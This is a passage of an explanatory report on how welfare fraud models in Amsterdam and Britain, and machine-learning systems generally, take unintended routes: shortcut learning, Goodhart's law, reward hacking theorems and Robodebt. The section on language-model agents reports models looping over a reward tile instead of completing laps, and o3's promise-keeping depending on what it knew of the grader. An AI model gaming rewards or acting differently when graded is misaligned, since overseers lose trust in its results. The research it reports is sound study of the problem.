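In the test, the repair did what the city wanted by making the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model balanced for migrants overall may still be unfair to migrant women.

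In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's register entry, it treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 incoming applications from June to August 2023 (the register lists April to July). This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

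The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

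Accounts of how the pilot worked differ. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on their earlier results, which may come from a different mix of applicants.

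### What went wrong

There is good evidence that investigations rose because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were worth investigating, which made it overestimate risk among ordinary applications, where such cases are rarer. If 7% of ordinary applications were worth investigating and the applications otherwise resembled the training cases, one scoring at the threshold of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The pilot also produced many false positives relative to missed cases, which suggests that the threshold was too low. Lighthouse Reports says that the city could easily have raised it.

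Nobody has established why the errors moved to other groups. The incompatibility theorems do not explain it, since they do not rule out equal false positive shares in a live trial. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, the weights may have suited the old cases but overcorrected on new ones, or the people judging the pilot's flags may have applied the label differently.

Chance may also have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants, half of them women, a gap of at least 22% between the sexes would arise by chance nearly one time in five. At 30%, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

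### Proof of a bad idea or a successful check

Critics opposed the project long before the results came in. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and reduce the number of inputs. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended safeguard on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because judging people's future behaviour from data about the past is not legitimate. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

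Amnesty International takes a similar position on all such systems. It wants public bodies to stop using risk profiling now and the practice to be banned, according to *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (van Trigt, 2026).

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and improve the model. People who share his view think the trial served its purpose because the city set criteria, measured the results and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for four years. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, takes a middle position and would allow welfare recipients to be profiled only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender.

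The pilot shows that a balanced result on past applications is poor evidence of balance in use, even after careful work. It cannot prove that a fair model is impossible, because it tested one model with a badly chosen threshold. It also does not resolve de Zwart's main objection, which would apply equally to a model that passed every test. The claim that the trial worked as a safeguard is only partly convincing, because applicants bore the risk of its errors. The city could have first run the model on new applications without using the results, as the Boston hospitals did with the revised sepsis model.

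Stopping the model did not make the process fair either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose selections its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 the city had postponed it several times.

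## Britain's fraud model for Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a fraud model nationally since 2021-22 and was still using it in 2026, whereas Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot of a few months. The British model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on a low income. The DWP has published figures on which groups the model refers for checks, but not the inputs behind those referrals.

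### From a request to a refusal

New claimants wait weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. Those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that after the department opened applications online, auditors suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. The department's response included the fraud model.

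The model gives each request for an advance a probability of being fraudulent. Its training label comes from "historic Advances outcome data", meaning what happened to earlier requests, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions' entry in the government's register of algorithms. The model sends requests that score above a threshold to an official, as Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains. The official reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. A refusal does not automatically end the Universal Credit claim, and the claimant can ask for an advance again.

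### Seven thousand refusals

The department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, disclosed the results in a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025). Over three years, officials had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model flagged, directly saving less than £5 million. In 2024-25 alone, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

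Schofield argued that better controls overall had indirectly prevented far more fraud. The department estimates fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap, and the department infers them from wider fraud statistics because it has no programme of random checks on advances. The model may deter fraudsters, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other controls.

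DWP also says the model is about three times as effective as random selection. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives the exact figure as 2.9 and describes the comparison group as half high-risk and half low-risk requests. This description must be incomplete, because even if officials found no fraud in the low-risk half, the fraud rate among high-risk requests would be only twice the rate for the whole group. DWP may have reweighted the group to match ordinary requests, but it does not explain this.

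Neither document gives the number of referrals, so the number of genuine applicants whom the model sent for checks is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated. Fraud of £60 million, the top of the range, would be 7.5% of the money advanced. If 7.5% of ordinary requests were fraudulent and the model was 2.9 times as good as chance, about 22% of its referrals would be correct. Officials would then have checked about 25,000 genuine requests to find the 7,000 they refused, and more if fraud is rarer. This estimate assumes that the fraudulent share of requests equals the fraudulent share of money, so it indicates only the likely scale.

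### Whom the model referred

The fairness assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often officials then refused the advance, which the department counts as a correct referral. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
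| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

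**Nationality.** The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and officials upheld about the same share of referrals in both groups. The department treats this as an inconsistency, because more referrals did not mean a higher share of correct ones, and gives it as a reason to retrain the model. A more favourable reading is that the model followed the real pattern of fraud, since it was about equally reliable for both groups. Even then, the fraudsters may not be foreigners, because, as the department points out, fraudsters lie about their circumstances. This reading also relies on only one of several measures of fairness, one much like the false discovery rate that Amsterdam rejected. Genuine applicants still bore an unequal burden, because for every 1,000 requests from each group, the model sent at least 2.27 times as many genuine ones for checks from non-UK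 nationals as from UK nationals.

Even if officials uphold the model's referrals equally often for both groups, the model may still be using an unintended route. In a hypothetical example, officials uphold 30% of referrals in each group, but a third of their refusals of foreign applicants are mistaken. Only 20% of the referred requests from foreign applicants are therefore fraudulent, but the published ratio of the two groups' rates would still be 1. If officials made the same mistakes in the past, the model could have learned them from its labels.

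The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, examined the question with access to classified information. It closed the case in August, assured that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This makes direct use of nationality unlikely but does not explain the 2.27, because other inputs can stand in for nationality, as in the Dutch tax authority's model. The IMA did not publish which inputs it had counted as "similar" or whether it had tested other inputs for a link to nationality.

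The results for older applicants are better evidence of a fault in the model, because officials disagreed with it more often about them. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials upheld a much smaller share of the older group's referrals. Trendall says the mismatch starts at 35, but in the department's tables it starts at 45, because the 35 to 44 group is the baseline. The department concedes that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for these ages.

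The figures don't identify the cause. The model may rely on some feature of a request that is common among older people and has little to do with fraud, which would be shortcut learning. It may have had too few older applicants to learn from, or the applicants may have changed since training.

The figure of 49.24 needs particular caution because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the requests. They can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from the older tax credits. The figure may be so high because such an age was once a good sign of an invented claim, and the move from tax credits then brought in genuine applicants of the same age. That would be a distribution shift, but nobody outside the department can check whether it happened. Because no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, the figure also implies that the model referred at most about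 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44.

The department calls the results for couples and for people with an illness consistent because both figures are below 1, and it counts them as a good outcome. It checks only the direction of the differences, not their size. The model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, but officials upheld their referrals only about a quarter as often. By that measure, its referrals of couples were less reliable than its referrals of people aged 55 to 65, which the department wants to correct. A gap in upheld referrals can arise without any error in the scores if one group has more requests far above the threshold, but the same explanation could apply to the age gap.

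### Whether an official's agreement is independent evidence

The department calls human review the "ultimate safeguard" and has taken more care over it than many agencies do. The official does not see the risk score and is not told that the model referred the request. Officials also review some requests that the model scored as low-risk, partly to guard against confirmation bias. Reviewing these requests also gives the department a chance to find fraud that the model misses, which should weaken any feedback loop.

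An official checking a request may still assume that something is wrong with it. How strongly they assume this depends partly on how many requests in the queue are controls, a figure the department has not published. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had studied automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output, but had received no reply when it published *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

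The larger problem is that the model seems to be trained and tested on the same kind of decision by officials. If officials wrongly refuse people who struggle to produce documents, the model can learn to refer such people, and the refusals that follow will count as correct. Hiding the score from officials does not help, because they can make this mistake without seeing it. A more independent check would follow refused applicants and count how many later proved to have a genuine Universal Credit claim, which officials assess separately. This check would still be imperfect, because a person entitled to Universal Credit can make a false statement when requesting an advance.

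Officials' decisions are therefore useful evidence when they contradict the model, as with older applicants, and much weaker evidence when they agree with it.

### Unrecorded characteristics and withheld inputs

The department tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion. The department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of a group respond, and too few of the people the model had marked as high-risk did. The threshold protects against misleading results from a small, self-selected group, but it leaves possible racial or sex discrimination unmeasured.

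The department also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 includes it in its definition of race. Computer Weekly reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 had treated age, disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics and found significant disparities in all four. The department blacked out the details when it released that analysis, so readers could not tell which groups the model had referred more often.

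The government's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form that public bodies use to describe their algorithms. Ministers introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for departments in 2024, though not by law. By April 2026 the register held 125 records, all but nine published since the start of 2025. The record for the advances model appeared in December 2025 with 17 fields withheld, including the model's name, type and training data.

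The department says fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection. That is a fair reason not to publish a list of inputs, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of referrals and the share that officials upheld, since fraudsters would learn little from those figures. It also doesn't rule out confidential testing, since the department showed classified material to the IMA. With access to the model, an outside team could change one characteristic at a time and compare the scores, as journalists did in Rotterdam.

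### The defence and its critics

The department argues that doing nothing would let fraudsters take public money, and that checking everyone would slow payments to all applicants. It reports that genuine applicants whom the model referred typically received their advance one day later than those who faced no checks. It concludes that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that continuing to use the model is proportionate.

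A one-day delay is short, but it affects people who asked for money because they could not wait. The figure is a median, so half of those applicants may have waited longer, and it excludes anyone an official wrongly refused.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a charity that has pressed the department for these documents, told Trendall that the small savings raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. The department did not say whether the savings exceed the cost of the model. Amnesty International argued in evidence to Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and used this to excuse itself from its legal duty. The lack of data does not prove discrimination, but it prevents the department from ruling it out.

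The Public Accounts Committee found that the department "has not yet done enough" to understand the effects of machine learning, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The charity also says that the model discriminated against older people, disabled people and certain nationalities. The later figures support this only in part, because the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than others.

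Welfare agencies elsewhere in Europe have faced similar accusations. According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International found in November 2024 that Denmark's automated welfare system made it harder for disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes to get benefits. That month, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that Sweden's system disproportionately selected marginalised groups for fraud investigations. In October 2024, Amnesty and other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the family benefits agency from scoring recipients. All three countries may have changed their systems since then. The alleged harms also differ, since Denmark's system affected access to benefits as well as who was investigated. None of these accusations alone establishes an unintended route, because officials may have chosen the inputs that disadvantaged these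 groups.

### What followed in 2026

In July 2025 the department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, then measure them again. It also planned to assess the model's effectiveness. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the correspondence, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on 3 September. It remains unclear whether the department has retrained the model.

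In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none of these figures, but stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the department still using the advances model, which sends requests to an official for review before payment.

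The department is now testing a model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff would still make every decision. The potential effect is much larger than with advances. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) estimates that these case reviews have saved £581 million, more than a hundred times what the advances model saved directly in three years. A mistaken review could also affect a household's regular income, while the advances model affects only an early loan.

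## Why designers did not foresee these routes

The teams behind the circling boat, the sepsis alarm and the Rotterdam fraud score missed the unintended routes for some of the same reasons. Their data fitted many methods besides the one they intended. Selecting for the highest score favoured methods that scored well because of errors in the score, and the search tried options that nobody had listed. Their organisations often used labels and tests that could not reveal the mistake.

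### Many rules fit the same examples

In Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons experiment, three rules fitted the training images equally well, and more images of the same kind could not have separated them. A changed image can, but each change exposes only some of the wrong rules:

| Rule | Same layout | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Correct | Correct | Correct |
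| Position | Correct | Guessing | Correct |
| Number of white pixels | Correct | Correct | Unreliable |

The researchers exposed the position rule by moving the objects, but a network that counted white pixels would have passed that test. A team that builds its own test images therefore has to think of a wrong rule before it can catch a model using it.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

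One of their examples, an epidemic forecast, has only two unknown numbers. While almost everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day and remains infectious for D days on average. Early cases then grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early records reveal this difference but not β or D separately. With invented numbers, two versions of the model fit the same early records:

| β | D | Early growth rate | Largest share of people infected at once |
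|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 days | 0.25 a day | 15% |
| 0.3 | 20 days | 0.25 a day | 53% |

Testing the forecast on a few early days held back from training would not show which version is right, even though one predicts a much worse epidemic.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting numbers. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

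The scores of ten trained copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Ten copies of a skin disease network differed in how well they handled some skin types, although chance could explain most of that variation.

Some shortcuts have a cause other than underspecification. In the cow and camel example, the ground rule scored higher than the shape rule on the training data, so any effective training procedure would have favoured it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and their example is a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. With a structural failure, every copy of the model should go wrong in a similar way, and avoiding the shortcut may reduce accuracy on the original data. When a task is underspecified, a better rule scores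 just as well as the shortcut, and arbitrary details of training determine which rule the model learns. An agency that retrains its model every year, as Rotterdam did, therefore cannot assume that a check on one version holds for the next.

### Why training settles on the simplest cue

When several rules fit the data, training tends to favour the simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit. They did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled among the images, but shuffling the vehicles had no effect.

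Shah and colleagues treat a cue as simpler when the boundary between the two classes needs fewer straight pieces. On artificial data, networks relied on a cue with a single straight boundary even when that cue could be right at most 95% of the time and more complex cues were always right. Combining several networks did not solve the problem.

The way training corrects errors helps explain why networks rely on simple cues. In a common method, each correction is proportional to the gap between the network's estimate and the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 1 and an untrained network estimates 0.5, a gap of 0.5. Once the network has quickly learned a simple cue that raises its estimate to 0.99, the gap is only 0.01, so a complex cue that it has barely begun to use now receives corrections one fiftieth as large. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes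 the same effect in images where texture matters. Networks learned from a few broad patterns, although the fine detail was a better predictor.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers can find networks that do use the vehicles in Shah and colleagues' images, so this preference is not a fixed limit on what networks can learn.

The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The expected cost of a rule, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

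cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest cost. With invented numbers for the animal pictures, the choice changes as follows:

| Rule | L | D | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the ground | 100 | 0.5 | Below 2,500 |
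| Shape of the animal | 1,100 | 0.1 | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| Shape plus signs of where the photograph was taken | 6,100 | 0 | Above 50,000 |

A model trained on little data learns the simple shortcut because the better rule takes too long to describe. Given a great deal of data, it can learn a complicated rule that also uses details of the data's source, and that rule may fail at a new location. Marty and colleagues tested this theory on digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks changed rules much as it predicted.

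Collecting more data of the same kind can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another. The theory also describes an ideal learner, and real training can fall short of it. Under the theory, Shah and colleagues' networks should have stopped relying on the 95% cue once they had enough data.

### How selection picks out errors

People who use a proxy usually know that it contains errors, but they may expect the errors to average out. Selection prevents this. In an invented example, a candidate's proxy score is M = V + E, where V is the candidate's true value and E is the error. V is 4, 5 or 6, E is −3, 0 or +3, and all nine combinations are equally common. The table shows the scores.

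| True value | Error −3 | No error | Error +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The average error is zero, but the three highest scores all have an error of +3. The highest scorer out of ten random candidates has an average score of 8.6 and an average true value of 5.6, while a random pick would average 5 on both. Picking the highest scorer therefore raises the score by 3.6 points but the true value by only about 0.6.

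Selection still does some good here. It becomes harmful when a few candidates have very large errors. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a fault that gives it a score of 100 although its true value is 0, and the rest are as before.

| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner exploits the fault | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
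| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 17.7 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 66.5 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99.4 | 0.0 |

A team that tried ten candidates would probably see a real improvement and no sign of trouble. If it then tried many more, the score would keep rising while the true value collapsed. The Freiburg search that found the Q\*bert bug involved 798,000 games.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this happens. In the regressional form, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, selection reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal have a common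 cause, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In the adversarial form, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a program trained to grade answers may learn to reward length. Selecting the answers it grades highest then produces longer answers that are no better.

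An imperfect proxy does not always make matters worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every candidate leaves the ranking unchanged. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm is weak if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, candidates at the top of the ranking tend to be worse the higher they score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true value can change as selection becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Designers who have seen only the early part of this change cannot tell which of the four patterns it will follow.

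Selection by score also harms people whose error is negative, such as Ben in the care programme example.

### What two theorems prove about proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can be certain that raising the proxy reward will never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) such that the first has the higher expected total proxy reward but the second has the higher expected total true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable.

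One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Switching from one choice of rooms to another then never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

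The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the second is almost twice as good for the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every slightly altered version of it. In such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The set of all policies that can act at random meets this condition. The set of policies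 that come within a fixed distance of the best also meets it, so ruling out poor performers does not help.

However, if the list of policies is finite and the policies do not all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between policies but does not rank them exactly as the true reward does. The theorem does not show that this proxy is useful or easy to find.

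Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, however small the loss and whether or not training would find that change. This includes cases where the proxy overlooks an excellent policy that training would never have reached. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving.

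In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied objectives that leave out something of value. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot maximizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

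The theorem has two further conditions. The first, stated loosely, is that any extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, the robot eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. If the first condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this outcome.

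Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The table uses an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
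|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designers would see both the proxy and the site improve. Past the midpoint, the site gets worse while the proxy keeps rising.

Neither theorem measures how likely harm is in a real system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that optimisation continues to its limit, whereas a hospital's model scores patients and then stops. They also prove that the person gains if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged or, under further conditions, if people update the proxy often enough. But both theorems undermine the belief that a roughly correct objective must be safe to optimise as far as possible.

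### Options that nobody listed

A search can try far more options than people can review. With four possible moves at each of 50 steps, an agent can choose among 4^50 sequences, or about 10^30. Designers have to judge these sequences by imagining ways to do the task, and they mostly imagine what a person would do.

When a network recognises objects as well as people do, observers assume that it also uses shape as people do. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption". The Gradient article contrasts this with the case of four pigeons that researchers trained to classify images of breast cancer. The birds' combined answers were 99% accurate, but nobody proposed using them in place of radiologists. People seldom suspect that software uses a strange method, although they readily accept that a pigeon might.

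*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) shows how quickly a search can settle on such a method. The paper adapts a set of small grid-based tests for language models. In each test, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, a small version of the CoastRunners problem, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the track.

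GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for the test, began stepping back and forth over one tile. Its written reasoning included a description of this movement, but the model carried on. The researchers also trained four smaller open models with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The two larger ones reached a visible reward of about 22 on Boat Race, while their hidden scores ended near 0. None of the four had shown such a gap before training.

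Completing laps would have earned roughly twice as much visible reward as the loop, and a hidden score of about 50. The reward was therefore only part of the problem, as the search also failed to find the behaviour with the highest reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. The models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they found the loop at once.

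The training method could then do little to correct them, because it compares attempts only within a group, here of four. If, for illustration, an agent completes a lap in one of every thousand attempts, only about 0.4% of groups contain a lap. In the rest, training can only reward the better loops.

Several standard remedies failed in the grids where the researchers tried them. A method that credits individual steps instead of whole attempts gave the same result. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe habit in another grid but did not prevent it. Showing the model ten past steps instead of two made no difference. A small bonus for varied output did not affect the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

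Training worked well in a grid where the visible reward matched the goal and the layout changed between training and testing. The experiments used small models and simple grids, and the researchers ended some runs of the largest model early. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a model can become stuck, but weak evidence of how often this happens in the most advanced models.

### Labels that organisations already hold

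Designers rarely start by asking what data the task needs, and often reuse what they already have. In one of Cristianini's examples, early search engines recorded which results people clicked instead of asking them which ones were useful. This was sensible because users saw a detailed summary of each page first, so a click probably meant that the page was relevant.

Companies later used the same click data to recommend content and increasingly to influence what users did. Because the measure stayed the same, nobody had to reconsider whether clicks were still a good proxy for these new purposes. Similarly, organisations created insurance bills to pay for care and fraud investigation records to handle individual cases. Designers later used the bills as labels for need and the records as labels for dishonesty.

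Organisations then test the model on more of the same records, which cannot reveal a faulty label. Such a test can also miss large errors that affect only a few cases. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate on past data, treatments were assigned at random, and the researchers keep separate data for testing, yet the treatment the model recommends is worthless. The treatment with the highest predicted benefit falls where there are few past cases and the prediction is badly wrong, and those few cases have little effect on average accuracy. The example is artificial, but any agency that acts only on the highest scores has reason to check the model's accuracy there separately.

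Once a model is in use, many of its errors leave no record. A hospital does not hear from a patient who never learned that a care programme existed, and a welfare agency does not see violations among people it never checks. An official who looks at a list of scores cannot observe the model's behaviour as directly as a game designer who watches the boat.

### Whether designers should have known

Some of these routes were foreseeable, but the people responsible did not look for them. Researchers already knew that less was spent on Black patients and that networks could recognise the hospital. Rotterdam never ran its own test for biased selection.

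The objection is much weaker for the Q\*bert bug or Thompson's evolved circuit, because nobody could reasonably have listed those in advance. But designers can expect that an unintended route may exist without predicting exactly what it will be. A team that knows about underspecification can test a model on a new camera or at a new hospital without guessing which cue it uses, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests of this kind. An agency that uses a model on thousands of people for several years has much less excuse for being surprised than a researcher running a short experiment on a game.

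### Whether better models will understand what people mean

Another objection is that this account describes systems that had no information beyond their objective. A capable language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people want, so it may need less specification. Çağatan and Zhao's results partly support this. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps in Boat Race without being told that this was the goal. When the researchers stated the goal to a related model, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The newest coding agents from some developers also cheat very little in tests.

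However, 22 is less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without instructions. A model can work out what people want and still not do it, as GPT-5-mini's comment on its own looping suggests. In the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment, what a version of o3 had learned about the grader strongly affected whether it kept a promise. Training on a faulty reward can therefore undo some of the benefit of understanding what people want.

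An AI system can also behave well by accident. In a grid that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received an excellent hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

Greater understanding would also do little to improve most of the hospital and welfare models in these cases, because they fit a formula to a label and do not read instructions. If the label is bad, a better formula reproduces its flaws more accurately. A language model could help designers by identifying problems with the choice of label, but they would have to ask it and act on the answer.

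### Robodebt, a rule that people wrote

None of these explanations applies to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015 and raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

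Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000, and then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while earning nothing. The average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, despite having reported every payment correctly.

People chose the averaging rule; a system did not learn it from training data or find it through a search. They could read the rule and could have found its fault with the arithmetic above. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law. Ministers kept defending the scheme after recipients complained and tribunal members ruled against its debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

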